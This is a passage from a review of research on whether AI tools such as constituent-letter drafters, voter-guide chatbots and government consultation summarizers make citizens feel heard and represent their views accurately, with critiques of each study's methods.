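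The American case has the opposite problem, because many of the anonymous commenters got the policy they wanted, but the agency's report does not show that their comments made a difference. They wanted AI models whose inner workings anyone can download to remain available, and the July 2024 report recommended against restricting such models for the time being. Aaronson and Moreno looked for traces of influence in official documents. This method can miss influence that officials never recorded, and it can mistakenly credit a comment that officials quoted to justify a decision they had already made.

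Citizens have to judge from the same documents whether the government used their comments. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average, 32% of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a public consultation. If a government used the comments but did not explain how, people who doubted it would have no reason to change their minds.

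### Whether small online acts replace larger ones

People may also stop participating because they feel they have already done enough. Critics of "slacktivism" argue that signing an online petition satisfies people's wish to help, so they skip meetings or marches. If this were common, AI tools that make small acts even easier could reduce participation that takes more effort.

The best-known experiments are in *The Nature of Slacktivism* by Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza (2014). In one, the researchers gave some people a poppy, the symbol of remembrance for dead soldiers, to wear in public, and gave others a poppy in an envelope. They then asked everyone to donate to veterans. The people given an envelope donated more. The researchers suggest that a public gesture satisfies the wish to look good, while a private one reminds people of their own values. People who felt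 a strong connection to the cause were less likely to stop at a public gesture.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh's *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?* (2013) found that people who signed an online petition were more likely to donate to a related charity afterward. But participants chose whether to sign, and those who cared about the issue were probably more likely to do both. Sandy Schumann and Olivier Klein's *Substitute or Stepping Stone?* (2015) reported that small online acts made people less willing to join offline action, because they felt they had already helped their group.

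These studies mostly measured donations or intentions within minutes of the first act, so they provide little evidence about habits over months or years. In surveys, which cover longer periods, people who take part online also tend to take part offline, but an interest in politics may explain both. The Kampala experiment provides a limited check on real behavior. The city's replies led people to send more reports, and five weeks later those people were as willing as the others to volunteer for a new project. Reporting garbage did not appear to reduce their willingness to help, but the increase in reporting was too small to rule that out.

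An AI-written letter may work like the visible poppy in the 2014 experiments if the tool invites users to post it on social media, since posting gives them the public credit that seemed to weaken further support. A letter sent only to a councillor brings no such credit, so it may work more like the hidden poppy.

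## Surveys and experiments on whether AI tools make people feel heard

Few studies of AI tools have asked citizens whether they feel heard. Most measure what people learned, how much they trust the government, or whether they would use the tool. Any of these can improve while external efficacy does not change, so a good result on one of them is only indirect evidence that AI tools restore efficacy.

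### Reading other residents' comments

VoicesView is a website that shows what people have told their city council. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Washington built it from recordings of 110 council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle, and report a trial of it in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*. Users pick one of four common issues or type in their own.

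When someone types "housing", a language model first writes an imaginary public comment about housing. The software then searches the transcripts for the ten real comments closest to it in meaning. The imaginary comment helps because a single word has little in common with a two-minute speech. In a test on council comments from 2023, this method raised the share of relevant comments among the top six from 49% to 84%. A model then summarizes the ten comments and links each claim to its source comment, so users can check the summary against video of the speaker. For the four common issues, the researchers chose the comments themselves and tried to balance opposing views.

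In the fall of 2026, 72 residents of the two cities filled in a survey, used the site, and answered nearly the same survey two days later. Half used the site actively for about seven minutes or less. The share who agreed with "I feel that my voice is heard in local government decisions that affect me" rose from 28% (20 people) to 46% (33 people), and the average answer rose by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. However, participants were no more convinced afterward that people who speak at meetings can influence the council, which about half believed both times.

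People felt more heard even though the site gave them no way to say anything to the council and they did not come to think that speaking works. The researchers think this happened because participants saw others raise concerns they shared. They cite earlier research in which the chance to speak made a decision seem fairer even when speaking had no effect on the outcome, and suggest that hearing a like-minded neighbor speak may do the same. If they are right, VoicesView raised one part of external efficacy without giving anyone more influence. When asked what a future tool should offer, 14 participants wanted to know what the council had decided or done, and one wrote, "I want to know if public opinion shaped decisions."

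The trial had no comparison group, so even the rise in feeling heard is uncertain. All 72 people used the site, and something else that happened in those two days could have changed their answers, including the first survey. That survey showed everyone the rule on public comment in their city, and a person who has just learned that residents may address the council might feel more heard without reading any comments. The survey also casts doubt on the rise from 53% to 74% in the share of participants who knew the rule, because they had all seen the right answer two days earlier.

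Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. They knew they were trying out a new tool, and they had to use it in earnest to earn their $20. But a general wish to please should have improved the other answers too, and belief in the speakers' influence did not change.

Two days is long enough to rule out a passing mood, but too short to show much about whether an effect will last until the next election or budget. In a related randomized experiment on false election rumors, AI-written warnings immediately raised people's confidence in national elections, but the researchers found no lasting effect of the same size after the vote.

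The participants were not typical citizens. Almost three-quarters had a university degree, 61% were Democrats and only 4% were Republicans. For the 17 people whose priorities differed most from what they thought their community wanted, the increase in feeling heard was about half that of the other participants. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but it would be expected if people feel heard because they hear others make their case.

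### Chatbots and voter guides

Tools that inform people could raise internal efficacy, provided that people notice they understand more. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots inform people, but not whether people notice the improvement. The lead researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They randomly assigned 1,147 British residents to research two of four political topics, such as immigration and climate change, with either a chatbot or an ordinary web search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount, but the chatbot users needed 6% to 10% less time. Changes in trust in institutions, experts and the media did not differ between the groups.

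In a second trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed the chatbot either to support the user's existing view or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably affected people's final beliefs.

None of this work measured efficacy. The closest evidence comes from a survey of 2,499 British adults that the same team ran just after the 2024 general election. About 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their electoral choice. Most of these users said it had not affected whether they intended to vote, but 79% of those who reported an effect felt encouraged rather than discouraged. People are poor judges of what influenced them, so this is weak evidence that chatbots lead anyone to vote.

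The trials used models from 2024, and newer chatbots can usually search the web. States United's *AI and Elections*, published before the 2026 US midterms, found that AI platforms were becoming more accurate but that ChatGPT and Google's AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common questions about voting. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots also got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. A voter who gets a confident but wrong answer about a registration deadline may feel better able to take part and then fail to.

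One group of researchers tried to avoid such errors by building a chatbot voter guide on vetted data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American elections. They tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas in 2024. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that people who used the guide became more likely to say they would vote than people who used whatever source they preferred. The guide's users also felt less hostile toward the other party and chose candidates who matched their policy views more closely. According to *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), users rated its information as unbiased.

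The reported results cover knowledge-related choices, feelings and intentions, but not efficacy. People who say they intend to vote also may not do so, and the experiments on plastic waste and school supplies showed a similar gap between intention and action for petitions and volunteering. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher asked people after the election whether they had voted, and found no clear effect on turnout.

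BallotBot answers questions about California's ballot measures using only the state's official voter guide, which ran to 144 pages in 2024. Ash and his co-authors randomly assigned 1,463 Californians to use either the chatbot or the guide. The chatbot made no difference to accuracy on basic questions, but on questions whose answers lay deeper in the guide, its users were 18% more accurate and took 10% less time. Chatbot users were also 73% more likely to look at information on further ballot measures when the researchers offered it. A week later, the two groups scored the same on a quiz taken without help.

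The chatbot also made people about half as likely as readers of the guide to be highly confident in a wrong answer. This complicates using internal efficacy to measure success, because the standard survey questions record confidence. A tool that taught people the limits of their knowledge could lower their scores while making them more competent.

The BallotBot study offers some support for the hope that AI helps the least informed most. To measure how burdensome people think it is to find things out, Ash and colleagues had them bid the amount they would need to be paid to answer another question. On average, the chatbot made no difference. It lowered the perceived burden among people who had known little about the ballot measure, but only if the researchers had told them how well they did with the chatbot the first time. People may need proof that a tool has made them more capable before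 they will act on it.

Learning about politics does not necessarily draw people into it. Macdonald (2026) reports three experiments in which nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party allegiance discussed their policy priorities with a voting-advice chatbot. They learned a great deal about politics but were no more likely to form an allegiance to a party.

Political scientists have begun to measure efficacy directly. In *The Power of Conversation*, Balogh, Greene and Luxton (2026) designed an experiment in which people talk to a live AI system about the European Parliament. Everyone gets the same content, but the experiment varies whether people can ask follow-up questions and whether the system's tone is friendly or neutral. Comparing the groups can show whether people feel more capable because of what they learned or because the conversation was pleasant. Other researchers have found that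 the effect of AI-generated political information on efficacy depends on the kind of information and on how much people already trusted AI and public institutions. An average across all users may therefore hide gains among people who trust AI and losses among people who don't.

### Government decisions made with AI

The AI tools discussed so far help citizens, but governments also use AI to process tax returns, benefit claims and other cases. Citizens who hear about this may conclude that they have less control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, explain why with principal-agent theory, which social scientists use to study delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it. The principal cannot watch everything the agent does, so the result may not be what the principal wanted. Homeowners have this problem with builders,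 and parliaments have it with the ministries that carry out their laws.

Although an AI system has no interests of its own, its output can depart from what the government intended, for example because of biased training data or a badly defined goal, and officials may be unable to see why. Wuttke and colleagues treat the public as the ultimate principal, since citizens live with the consequences of what officials delegate. They identify three tensions. To illustrate them, suppose a city uses AI to decide which complaints about unsafe housing its inspectors investigate first.

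Assessability is whether anyone can understand how the system reaches its decisions. A tenant whose complaint lands at the bottom of the list may get no explanation, and the inspector may not be able to give one. Dependency is whether the city can take the task back. If it has let go the staff who sorted complaints, the city may have to keep the system even when it works badly. Contestability is whether the tenant can challenge the decision. The city might let her appeal to an official, but an official with too many cases may simply confirm the software's recommendation.

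Wuttke and colleagues use these tensions to make a prediction they call "failure by success". AI makes services faster and cheaper, which people like, so the government uses more of it. As it spreads, people notice that they can no longer understand, reverse or challenge decisions, and support for the government falls.

Their experiment tested whether people react this way once they know about the tensions. In it, 1,198 people in the United Kingdom each read three short texts, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. For each topic, they were randomly assigned a version that described officials doing the work, AI handling routine tasks with clear advantages, or the same advantages plus a paragraph on one of the three tensions.

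People who read a text that mentioned only the benefits of AI trusted government half a point more than people who read about officials doing the work (3.71 against 3.21 on a seven-point scale), but they also felt a greater loss of control, by 0.36 points. When a text mentioned one of the tensions, trust was lower than among people who read about officials, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. Of the people who read about dependency, 82% felt a lack of control, compared with 45% of those who read about officials. Around two-thirds of the people who read about any of the tensions wanted the state to use less AI.

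The wording of the questions may have inflated these effects. One of the two trust statements was that the government makes "quick and good decisions", and people had just read about AI's efficiency. One of the two control statements was that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect one's life, which fits an AI system. A person could agree with that statement after reading the text and still think that her member of parliament listens to people like her. Perceived control is therefore close to external efficacy but not identical.

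A bigger weakness is that no text described human officials who give no reasons and allow no appeal. Such officials exist, and reading about them might also have made people feel powerless. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike government they cannot understand or challenge, but not that they dislike it more when AI makes the decision. People's reactions within minutes to a hypothetical text also cannot show that trust will decline over years of real use, as "failure by success" predicts.

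The split between trust and control is still a reason to measure both. If the two reflected the same underlying satisfaction, they would have moved together. A study that measures only trust can therefore find a positive result while people feel they are losing their say.

### Replies and chatbots from legislators

The best-known experiments on AI-drafted replies have this limitation. Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, both then at Cornell University, showed people several replies to a constituent's message and asked whether "the legislator can be trusted". Some participants knew which replies came from AI and others didn't. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) reports that boilerplate earned less trust than replies written by a person with AI support, by AI under human supervision, or by AI alone, particularly when a human had been involved.

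The experiments were run when ChatGPT was new, and no one seems to have replicated them with current models. Today's models write better replies, which would probably widen the difference between AI replies and boilerplate. But people have had three more years to get used to AI-written text, and a personal tone may no longer impress them.

Kreps and Jakesch also contributed to a study by Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023), in which 120 people played the part of legislative staff answering constituents' e-mails. The participants worked faster and were more satisfied when the AI drafted a whole reply than when it suggested one sentence at a time, and they mainly edited what it gave them. This would help an office with thousands of unanswered letters. But staff who wrote their own replies had to work out what the constituent wanted, and staff who only edit a draft can skip that step. The office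 could then send a warmer reply while learning less about the constituent's concerns. The GovLab, a research center that favors such tools, concedes that it is uncertain whether faster replies will make politicians more willing to act on what people tell them.

AI-drafted replies may win trust, but most Americans do not want to interact with AI that is openly a chatbot. In *Constituent Engagement Survey Results*, Moses, Neblo and Minozzi (2025) surveyed 1,001 US adults with the help of a congressional subcommittee. They asked how likely people were to take part in activities with their elected officials, and how effective each activity was as a way for members of Congress "to hear from people like you". Each person rated about half of the activities, and 508 rated the chatbot.

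| Activity | Likely to take part | Consider it effective |
|---|---|---|
| In-person town hall with an independent moderator | 61% | 68% |
| Online town hall | 58% | 58% |
| Online platform where users post comments and vote on them | 65% | 56% |
| Question-and-answer session on social media | 58% | 52% |
| Newsletters by e-mail | 64% | 42% |
| Short updates by text message | 68% | 41% |
| AI chatbot on the member's website | 31% | 21% |

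More than half of respondents said they were unlikely to use the chatbot, including 42% who said they were very unlikely to. The effectiveness ratings partly reflect what people like. Twice as many people called a newsletter effective as called a chatbot effective, even though a newsletter gives a member of Congress no way to hear from anyone. The question also didn't specify what the chatbot would do. People may have pictured the kind that keeps customers away from a company's staff, and they might have given a higher rating to one that passed their views on to the member.

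In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Neblo (2025) told Congress that comparing constituent engagement to customer service is the central problem. Members may think they serve constituents well if they answer quickly, but citizens want to be partners in government. Respondents asked for conversations like "talking to a neighbor" and for members who explain their decisions. Neblo recommends that Congress use AI to process large amounts of public input and to support live meetings, but not to replace them. He has run experiments with online town halls for almost two decades and has an interest in their success. His strongest figure, that 94% of participants would do another, comes from people who had already agreed to attend one.

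The same survey suggests that a drafting tool could address only some of the reasons people don't contact Congress. Among the 782 people who had not contacted a member of Congress in the past year, 47% said it was too difficult or took too much time, and AI can reduce both the difficulty and the time. But 41% said their member did not care about the concerns of people like them, and 35% said the member would not change his or her mind. A better letter does not resolve these doubts about whether contacting a member would work. People could give several reasons, so some of those who cited the effort may also have thought contacting a member was pointless.

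### AI moderators and campaign chatbots

Many people object to AI in political conversation before they have tried it. In a 2025 study, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a citizens' discussion run by an AI system than an otherwise identical one run by a human facilitator, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse.

People's experience of AI in a discussion can be better than they expect. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had AI write statements summing up small groups' shared positions. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* notes that these statements won broader agreement than the ones human mediators wrote. This is compatible with what Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found, because they asked people to imagine a discussion, while Tessler's participants took part in one. For a city, though, Jungherr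 and Rauchfleisch's finding may matter more. If the prospect of an AI moderator keeps wary residents at home, only those who don't mind AI will come, and their satisfaction will be weak evidence of how everyone else would feel. People can also agree with a statement without feeling heard, since a bland one may offend nobody but leave out the point a participant cared about most.

For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom in February and March 2026. Each person named an issue that mattered to them and then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk about it. They randomly varied whether the conversation would be with a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the campaign wanted to inform or to persuade. The table gives the effect of each difference,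 in points on a seven-point scale.

| | AI instead of a human, US | AI instead of a human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02* | −0.03* | −0.18* | −0.23 |
| Feeling that it threatens one's freedom of opinion | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Expected good effects | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
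| Wish to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Poor opinion of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

*Could easily be due to chance.

People disliked both AI and persuasion, but for different reasons. An attempt to persuade them felt like pressure. A chatbot felt much less threatening, but they thought it was the wrong way to conduct politics and blamed the organization that used it. Where the two interacted at all, AI did less additional damage to a campaign that was already trying to persuade, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected each to make the other worse.

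The first row is surprising because people objected to the chatbot but were just as willing to talk to it, in contrast to the earlier finding on discussions. This may be because few people look forward to talking to an opposing campaign in any case. Average willingness was below the middle of the scale in both countries, which left less room for a chatbot to lower it. People also cared deeply about the issues, and some may have welcomed any chance to argue their side.

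A more encouraging result came from the British sample, where the more people tended to avoid political conversations, the more favorably a chatbot affected their willingness to take part, compared with a human. The US sample showed a similar pattern, but it could have been due to chance. People who dread arguing with a stranger may find it easier to tell a machine what they think, and if the machine passed their views on, officials could hear from people who now stay silent.

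All the participants knew from the text when they would be talking to AI. A campaign that hides its chatbot will avoid the penalty until someone finds out. Organizations that disclose their use of AI therefore lose some goodwill, including small citizens' groups that use it because they have no staff to make calls.

### Knowing that other people's letters may come from AI

AI may also affect people's sense of their own influence even if they never use it. A resident who hears that campaigns send thousands of AI-written letters may wonder whether anyone will believe hers is real.

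*Generative AI like ChatGPT could help boost democracy* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a survey experiment of American adults in June 2023, half of whom had never contacted an elected representative. Some respondents read an e-mail to a state legislator about school funding and learned that ChatGPT had written it, while a control group read the same e-mail without being told. The first group became more supportive of using AI to write to politicians. Schiff and Schiff expected that they would also be keener to write, but seeing one example of how AI could make the task easier did not have that effect.

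Other respondents read a warning that AI can produce so many messages that politicians might come to doubt whether they were from real people. Compared with the control group, these respondents thought legislators would pay less attention to e-mails, and that e-mails would have less influence on legislators' opinions or decisions. In terms of the cost-benefit account, the warning lowered their estimate of the chance that writing would work. That belief is close to external efficacy, so the result supports the pessimists. However, it comes from a single survey early in the history of chatbots. The survey measured what people thought just after reading a warning, so it doesn't show how many had already reached the same conclusion on their own.

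Even these respondents supported using AI in political communication. Schiff and Schiff suggest that people may expect the technology to improve or may see no better alternative. Each person may also hope to gain from the tool even if everyone's letters lose value, much like the job applicants on Freelancer.com.

People who trusted the government more, or who had already been in contact with it, were less likely to support AI letters. Schiff and Schiff think these people may want to protect the influence they have. They may also know from experience that officials respond to personal letters, and expect large numbers of AI letters to make officials less responsive to personal ones.

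*The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) describes a larger planned experiment on whether awareness of AI changes how much people feel that politicians value their messages, and whether they still intend to write. The experiment distinguishes between individuals who use AI to draft their own e-mails and advocacy groups that use it across a whole campaign. If only campaign use discourages people, a city could offer residents a drafting tool without making them feel that writing is pointless. But if individual use also discourages people, each new user would slightly weaken other people's belief that their letters count.

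## Tests of whether AI summaries and drafts represent what people say

A citizen's view has to reach officials before it can change what they do. The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The report comes from the Incubator for AI, the government unit that built Consult, a tool that uses language models to sort the responses. If such a tool leaves out someone's view, her response is only symbolic unless an official happens to read the original.

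### How thousands of responses become a summary

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes the process. A model processes the responses to each question in batches and lists the themes it finds. It repeats this several times with the responses in a different order, because the order can affect which themes it finds. Another model merges similar themes into one list. Officials then read a random sample of responses and reword, add or remove themes. Next, several models label every response with the themes it mentions, and a label stands only if most of them agree. Software counts the labels, and officials write the report from the counts and from responses they choose to quote.

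Suppose 15,000 people respond to a plan for new bus stops, and one wheelchair user points out that one stop has no dropped curb. The model may not list her point, because only one person made it. If it does, the merging step may fold it into "accessibility", or an official may remove it as too specific. The labeling models may miss it in her response. Even if they find it, it will have the lowest count, and the official writing the report may quote someone else. CAT is meant to prevent this by keeping a separate list of "golden insights", rare themes that could matter for policy.

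Consult could also distort a view in another step. According to *Consult*, a page from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the tool records whether each response agrees or disagrees with the proposal, then rewrites the themes in neutral language. For example, "unfair to small shops" might become "effect on small shops". If the model has misread a person's position, their response will appear under the right theme but be recorded on the wrong side.

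The transport department measured how many themes CAT misses when it first lists them. Human researchers had found 165 themes in the answers to 11 survey questions, and CAT, working without their list, found 124 of them, or 75%. The share ranged from 57% to 85% across questions. A theme missing from CAT's list stays missing in later steps unless a reviewer notices. In a 2024 test that the department cites, a model that labeled responses with its own themes matched human work much less closely than models usually do when humans supply the themes.

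### How closely the labels match those of human readers

Most evaluations report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of a human reader's labels that the tool also gave and the share of the tool's labels that the reader also gave. If a reader labels a response with three themes, and the tool labels it with two of those and no others, the score is 0.8.

| Responses | Tool compared with human readers | Human readers compared with each other |
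|---|---|---|
| Consult: cosmetic procedures in Scotland | 0.76 | 0.81, in an earlier evaluation |
| Consult: water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
| Consult: disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| CAT: readers who had not seen its labels | 0.75 | Not given as F1 |
| CAT: readers who corrected its labels | 0.93 | Not given as F1 |

The benefits result looks best for Consult, but the comparison favored the tool. The 125 reviewers saw Consult's labels first and ticked boxes to change them, typically spending 19 seconds on a response. They left 73% of responses unchanged. If two reviewers each did this and their corrections were unrelated, both would leave the same response unchanged only 53% of the time. Each would then seem to agree with Consult more than with the other reviewer, regardless of how good the labels were. Experts had also given more feedback on the themes between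 the two comparisons.

CAT scored much lower when readers had worked independently, which also suggests that seeing the labels first affects the scores. Different questions and improvements to the tool may explain part of the gap.

The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* makes another uneven comparison for the water consultation. It reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Agreeing with at least one of two groups is easier than agreeing with a particular one. A tool that matched each group on 55% of responses, and both at once on 35%, would score 75% on this measure. On the F1 scores, which are a fairer comparison, Consult still did slightly better than the human groups did with each other.

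Consult leaves out a correct theme more often than it adds a wrong one. In the benefits evaluation, reviewers added a theme 19,047 times and removed one 6,498 times. In *Consult Evaluation*, a report on the Scottish test, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times for points outside the list of themes, while Consult used it 47 times. About a third of the time that reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Some of these respondents had presumably given a reason that the tool had no theme for. Other cases were reviewers' mistakes or their way of marking a negative response.

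The reviewers realized afterward that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult shortened before anyone labeled a response. In the later benefits consultation, officials chose the themes from the long list, and reviewers found a point outside the agreed themes in 4.5% of responses, compared with 14% in Scotland. The two consultations covered different topics, but having officials choose the themes probably helped.

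CAT showed the opposite pattern in the test where readers had not seen its labels. On average, it gave 90% of the labels that the readers gave, but only 71% of its own labels matched theirs, and a wrong label credits someone with a point they did not make.

Neither tool seems much less accurate for some groups than for others. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability and 0.815 for those who did not. CAT's accuracy did not vary systematically with age, education or first language on the three questions the department checked. However, only seven respondents in that check had no formal qualifications, and it did not cover the step where CAT lists themes.

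### Money saved and decisions changed

Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses on water regulation in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The Department for Transport estimates that a medium-sized consultation costs £80,000 to £100,000 and that CAT saves 50% to 70% of that.

The UK government also says that Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. This doesn't show that the public's responses changed the decision. The responses "informed" the recommendations of the Independent Water Commission, according to the UK government's *Independent Commission for Water*, but so did other evidence, and ministers might have abolished Ofwat anyway. The team also read responses from "stakeholders" in detail by hand to make sure it had considered their perspectives. In a review of the water industry, these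 probably included companies and campaign groups. If so, the team read organized interests' responses closely, while most responses from the public were only labeled and counted.

Future use may involve less human checking than these tests did. Computer Weekly reports that the UK government plans to use Consult on major consultations without officials manually reviewing every response. The government says officials will still use a dashboard to review the themes and how responses fit into them.

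### Whether summaries cover minority opinions

Matching human labels does not show whether respondents would recognize their views in the finished summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) comes closer to testing this. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions about topics such as tariffs and tipping, and had language models summarize them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion. They also rated how informative, neutral and useful for policy the summary was.

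Asking people to rate every summary would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small model to predict the ratings. They used it to score 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Across all four qualities, GPT-5 Mini scored highest, at about 4 out of 5, and the smallest Qwen3 model scored lowest, at about 3.4 (0.62 and 0.55 on the predictor's scale, where a rating of 1 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75). Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then leveled off.

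For two of the questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI changes life, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than the rest. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs (roughly 0.6 points on the five-point scale) and was about 0.02 on AI (roughly 0.2 points).

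The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, whether or not the people who held them thought so. The average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so the minority's small size doesn't explain the result. The two methods mostly identified different people. Those who felt they were in a minority often expressed common views hesitantly, while those with unusual arguments, such as that tariffs start useful conversations about race, often didn't know their views were rare.

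The scoring model's predictions correlated at only about 0.48 with people's ratings. The model may also detect common opinions better than rare ones, and so give rare ones low scores even when the summary covered them. Comparing random groups doesn't rule this out. A summary also shouldn't give a view held by 2% of people as much space as one held by half. The gaps are still reasonable evidence that AI summaries cover minority views less well, but they are small, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

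### What models argue when they comment on rules

Drafting tools could also lose people's views before any official sees them. Under the US notice-and-comment procedure, agencies publish proposed rules and must consider public comments on them. For *DOCKET* (2026), Spangher, Peale and colleagues collected 42.3 million such comments, sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, and compared some with comments that language models wrote about the same rules.

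They first traced what agencies did with the human comments. Language models split each rule into separate requirements, each comment into separate claims, and each agency's published explanation into responses. Software found passages with similar meanings, a second model scored the likely pairs, and a language model made the final judgment on the more promising ones. They tested the method on a 2017 proceeding on Internet regulation in which the agency had cited individual comments by number, and the method recovered 88% of the known links.

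The team then looked at requirements that had changed between the proposal and the final rule. When an agency had modified a requirement, the new text took wording from 11% of the matching comments and reflected another 12% in different words. For newly added requirements, the shares were 26% and 32%. Human reviewers confirmed 80% of the sampled cases in which the model had found copied wording.

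Copied wording is better evidence of influence than a mention in an official report, but agencies sometimes plan a change before anyone comments. The percentages also cover only requirements that changed, so they don't measure how likely an average comment is to change a rule. The method linked about 18% of all comments to any agency response.

Spangher and colleagues gave five AI models 558 sets of proposed rules and asked how each rule should change. Without special instructions, only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a claim made by a real commenter. The table compares GPT-5 mini with human commenters.

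| Share of claims that | Human commenters | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Make a procedural argument | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argue from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Draw on personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Oppose the proposal outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Ask for a modification | 43.8% | 85.9% |

Telling a model to write as a labor union or an advocacy group changed the position and tone of its text much more than the arguments. Text from four of the five models agreed with unions less than with any other group. Other human commenters also agreed with unions relatively little, but the models' text agreed with unions even less.

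This resembles the earlier example of the tenant who asks a tool what to say and sends whatever it writes. Her letter would probably sound like a lawyer's and leave out the damp in her bedroom. The experiment is weaker evidence about the tenant who dictates her own complaint, because the models had no citizen's account to work from. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules raised its share of matching claims from 18% to 25%, so people who supply their own facts may get much better drafts. The GPT-5 models also ran at a low reasoning setting, and stronger models are now available.

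Spangher and colleagues warn that a summarizing tool with the same tendencies would give an agency "what the median lawyer would have said". That is plausible, but they tested models that wrote comments, and a model summarizing real comments receives the personal stories as input.

### Votes and summaries in Bowling Green

In early 2025, the government of Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the fast-growing city of Bowling Green, asked residents what they wanted the area to become over the next 25 years. People could post ideas on a website and vote on other people's. PBS reports that nearly 8,000 residents, about a tenth of the city's population, took part over 33 days. They posted 3,940 ideas and cast more than a million votes. Sensemaker, an AI tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, then turned the ideas and votes into a report.

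Because people vote on each other's suggestions, an official who doubts the AI summary can look up how many supported a particular idea. An unusual suggestion can also win support before a model is used to identify themes. In an ordinary consultation, people don't see each other's responses, so no one knows how many would have agreed with the wheelchair user about the curb.

Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* says the tool saved an average of 28 days of work and that 83% of residents surveyed expected the AI report to lead to a better plan. Google sells the underlying model. Neither figure measures the summary's agreement with human readers, so they provide little evidence of its accuracy.

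No decision clearly changed because of the exercise. Warren County Judge-Executive Doug Gorman, the county's top elected official, told the Bowling Green Daily News that redeveloping the riverfront had "over 80% positive feedback," but local leaders may have favored the idea already. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) cites the residents' ideas, but its recommendations also draw on working groups and on a workshop that more than 40 local leaders attended in 2023. To show that the exercise influenced the plan, the county would have to identify a priority that those leaders had not planned to include.

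### US agencies and the duty to answer comments

American agencies now use AI to process public comments on proposed rules. According to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment. The Environmental Protection Agency has been developing a tool to find "substantive material" in comments, according to the National Law Review. Spangher and colleagues count at least seven agencies that report using AI for comment analysis, and note the lack of systematic evaluations. Without them, there is little basis for judging how well these tools match human readers, what they save or whether they have changed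 a rule.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs notice and comment, anyone may submit "data, views, or arguments." Courts have interpreted it to require agencies to respond to significant comments. A comment is significant if it raises a relevant point that could give the agency reason to change the rule, no matter how many people make it. If 40,000 people send the same two sentences opposing a rule on cranes, and one engineer shows that the agency has miscalculated the safe load, the agency must respond to the engineer's point and can answer the 40,000 together.

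A tool that counts supporters and opponents would report almost unanimous opposition and could miss the engineer's comment. The British evaluations give rare themes less weight because they measure success partly by whether the most common themes keep their rank. Under American law, a court could send the whole rule back to the agency for overlooking one technical comment. The Environmental Protection Agency's tool is closer to what the law requires, provided it rarely misses anything substantive.

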